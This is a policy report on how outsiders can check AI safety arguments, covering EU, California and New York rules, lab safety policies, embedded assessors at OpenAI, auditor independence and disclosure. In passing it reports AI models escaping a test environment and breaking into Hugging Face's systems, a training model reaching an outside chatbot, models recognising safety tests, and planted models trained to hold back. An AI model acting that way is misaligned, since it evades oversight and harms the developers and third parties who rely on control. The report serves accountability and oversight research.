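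The size of the test matters because a poor method can easily pass a small one by luck. Suppose a poor method finds 60% of the hackers and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. It would pass the first round about 5% of the time, and the retry raises that to about 8%. A good method that finds 90% of the hackers, with the same rate of false alarms, would pass the first round about 94% of the time. If there were only five hackers and the method had to find four, the poor method would find at least four about a third of the time.

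The stopping condition is the part a team will most want to leave vague. AISI might have good reasons to continue after a failure, such as the outside researchers having trained the models badly. It should raise that objection when Apollo Research approves the design, before anyone knows the score. If it still decides to continue after a failure, it can publish its reasons next to the original commitment so that readers can judge them.

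A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. Models trained to hold back may be easier to catch than models that learned to do so on their own, and a method that works on the models of 2027 may not work on those of 2030. But if AISI couldn't find the planted hackers, it would have little reason to expect to find ones that nobody planted.

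## What do laws and company policies let outsiders check?

Almost every outside check of an AI safety argument described so far either had the developer's agreement or needed only public documents. A company can refuse to show METR anything, and a research team can refuse to register a stopping condition. By December 2026, governments required some disclosure about the most capable models, but no law discussed here gives an independent reviewer the right to test the assumptions behind a safety case. The European Union's rules come closest, because they require a developer to explain to a regulator why a model's risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion.

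### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from their most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act's voluntary *Code of Practice*, from July 2025, gives companies one way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

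For each new model, a company that signed the Code sends the Commission's AI Office a *Model Report*. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to the falsifying conditions in an assumption register. The Code doesn't require the rest of the register, so a report can comply without naming an owner for each assumption or showing that anyone tried to prove it false.

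The conditions can also be very general. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It commits OpenAI to updating a Model Report if the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident. The discovery that a model had recognised its safety tests would presumably count too, but outsiders could not tell how much test recognition would require an update.

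The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. But the evaluators don't have to examine the argument. They could satisfy the Code by measuring how well the model hacks computers, without learning whether a reward function had used its chain of thought as input. The public may see only a summary of the Model Report.

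Incident reporting also has a gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines did not cover the kind of event OpenAI had just confirmed, a case of misaligned behaviour involving a German wiki.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee good practice. Mistral, a French company that signed it, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index came out in July, before enforcement began, so the next edition will be a fairer test of the law.

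### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

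SB 53 gives written assumptions some legal weight. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's mistaken "negligible" answer to METR in 2025 would probably have been exempt if the law had been in force and Anthropic had published the answer. But a company should find it easier to prove that a statement was reasonable if it can show how it checked.

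New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's SB 53 closely. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check a safety argument.

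OpenAI has backed two more California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

### What the companies promise

Companies' safety policies tend to be vague about what outsiders can check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features that developers' policies shared in 2025 and describes it as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight.

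Anthropic made the firmest commitment in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. The policy requires an outside review only in some circumstances, and the reviewers then see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. The policy doesn't prescribe a list of assumptions, so it was Anthropic's choice to state in the August report which claims depended on the first one.

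Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of the dangerous levels of ability defined in its Frontier Safety Framework. Some large-scale internal uses need one too. Under the September 2025 version, a governance body inside the company decides whether the case is good enough for release, and the company doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside.

*OpenAI* has changed its rules the most in 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting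 the framework.

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so today's documents may not meet the standard of an aircraft safety case. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers should review each case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Several vetoes are better than one, but the reviewers include the head of research and the chief scientist, who both work for OpenAI.

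OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by staff, and use by the public. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Outsiders test the most capable models only before the move to public use. The move to staff use is also risky, because the model then gains access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code.

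Unlike most policies, the November statement includes some claims that an auditor could test. One is that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which an auditor could check by giving the order and timing the response. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide to stop the model. In September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A useful drill would time the whole sequence, including the decision.

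| Rule or policy | Must the developer state its assumptions? | Must an outsider check them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Partly: a justification and the conditions that would undo it | No. Outsiders test the model, with exceptions, and the AI Office receives the report. |
| California's SB 53 | No, only a framework and summaries of risk assessments | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, much as in California | No |
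| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Not as a list, but it must publish its argument | In some circumstances |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | In effect, when a model needs a safety case | No |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Partly, as in the EU Code | No. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts. |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | In effect, if the documents become real safety cases | No. Senior managers review them. |

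### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has gone beyond its written policies by inviting outsiders in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internals of AI models). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. (He is the blogger cited earlier as thezvi.)

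Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions; strong tests do not bring out subversion; models have not attempted subversion during internal use; and the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. These claims are effectively load-bearing assumptions. Apollo will get training data, records of changes made during training, and saved intermediate versions of the models, so it can look for the kind of fault that Anthropic had to find for itself.

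The third claim can't be tested without a definition of "internal use". The Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's most serious known incident, took place during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. If OpenAI counts that evaluation as research, "internal use" excludes the breach.

Outside assessors' access to employees is more restricted than their access to data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which fits METR's experience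 with the Opus 4.6 report.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This resembles METR's 2025 checklist but improves on it, because readers can learn that the company refused to answer.

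### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and calls the arrangement self-regulatory (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

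Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that under the plan, the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders will be able to see if a company misses a deadline, but a company can hire an auditor on time and still give it very little to read.

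Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai would benefit from rules that require accreditation. The question is still a good one, because the accord makes the audited companies the auditors' customers.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

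| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, and mainly about one system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, covering the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across systems and the organisation | Not yet feasible |
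| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

They want higher levels to come with more access, including to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. METR's autumn 2026 work at Anthropic probably reached the depth of AAL-2 on one question, how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It wasn't an AAL-2 audit, which would also cover matters such as information security and how managers make safety decisions. The assessments at OpenAI are also deep in places, but each covers a narrow subject.

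Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their own assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. For example, an audit that relied on alignment tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 would have lapsed when AISI reported how often the model considered that it might be in a test. None of the laws above has such a rule for outside reviews.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives outsiders a more modest role. Its 2025 technical report on third-party assessment treats them mainly as a supplement to the developer's own work. They can confirm a result, test how robust it is, or bring expertise that the developer lacks. This is useful and cheaper than a full audit, but if the developer picks the question, an assumption it has overlooked may go unchecked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their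 own criteria and to change the scope when they find something unexpected.

### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. A detailed account of how a company trains its models could help competitors, and a list of weaknesses in its monitors could help an attacker or a model evade monitoring.

Showing the evidence to a few people under strict conditions solves much of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The second idea adds the assumption that the summaries are accurate and complete, so an auditor would want to compare some of them with the originals.

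The public's best substitute for the full text is an explanation of what was redacted and why. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe the character of what they removed and justify removing it, as far as their reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an official who later doubts a redaction can check it.

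Some restrictions go further than redaction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but can't publish results about such models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so the public won't see this assessment's results about that kind of model.

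Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is much better than nothing. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI could do better by agreeing in advance to publish a one-line verdict on internal models, such as "the evaluations did not support the company's claim". METR and Redwood Research have already reported on the Hugging Face breach, so it is clearly possible to publish something about an internal model.

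### Reviewers whom the developer pays or chooses

Refusing payment removes only part of a reviewer's dependence on the company. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing power, approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. The report also said that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence.

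There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

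The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of independent appointment from that of repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's intentions. Still, an AI version wouldn't be hard to design. Developers could pay into a common fund, a body they don't control could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of the work.

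Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one set up for auditors of American public companies after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the body's standards. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. AI has few qualified auditors, and strict rules about past employment would exclude many of them. Cooling-off periods and public disclosure of conflicts of interest are a reasonable compromise while the profession is small.

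None of this gives a company a reason to accept a strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and that insurers could ask for them too.

### Short release schedules

Apollo's assessment will take four months and Transluce's six weeks. If a developer releases a better model every two months, the reviewed model will be two versions out of date by the end of a four-month review. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, but doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models often could use that exception repeatedly. The new model will get its own report, but people may keep using the old model without an updated report.

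Models change faster than much of what an auditor needs to check. The code that sends text to a reward function, the rules about who can stop a training run, and the monitoring system may last through several releases. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of the parts that change slowly, automated monitoring of those that change quickly, and an extra review after a major release or a serious incident. For the chain-of-thought assumption, the auditor could approve an automated test of the reward inputs once and then receive its results for every training run. Before a release, the auditor would only have to look at what had changed.

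Publication can also come too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when someone could exploit the problem, such as a flaw in a monitor. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish even if it hasn't. A similar limit would suit AI, but findings that don't help attackers, such as "this survey doesn't support the conclusion", shouldn't have to wait.

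### Records that could end up in court

A good register shows that a company knew about a problem, when it knew, and who decided to accept it. After an accident, a claimant's lawyer could use it as evidence against the company. The company's own lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less, or to hold a premortem under legal privilege, which could keep the record from auditors as well as the court. Laws can also discourage detail, because SB 53 punishes false statements but doesn't require detailed ones, so a cautious company might publish something too vague to be false.

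Under American law, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an air accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over it, but claimants can use the investigators' factual records. The board can therefore write frankly about causes without deciding who pays. But this protection covers an independent investigator. A developer's own register of assumptions is more like an airline's maintenance log, which a court can demand.

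Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would apply only to auditors who follow established best practice, and legislators would have to avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue. For a developer's records, the protection could cover writing down a doubt but not releasing the model despite it. A company that recorded "the filter may miss hidden instructions" would face less legal risk for having written it down if it then tested the filter, but not if it ignored the doubt.

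Regulators can also receive candid material in confidence. California's public-records law exempts incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use that developers send to the state. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the state to read them.
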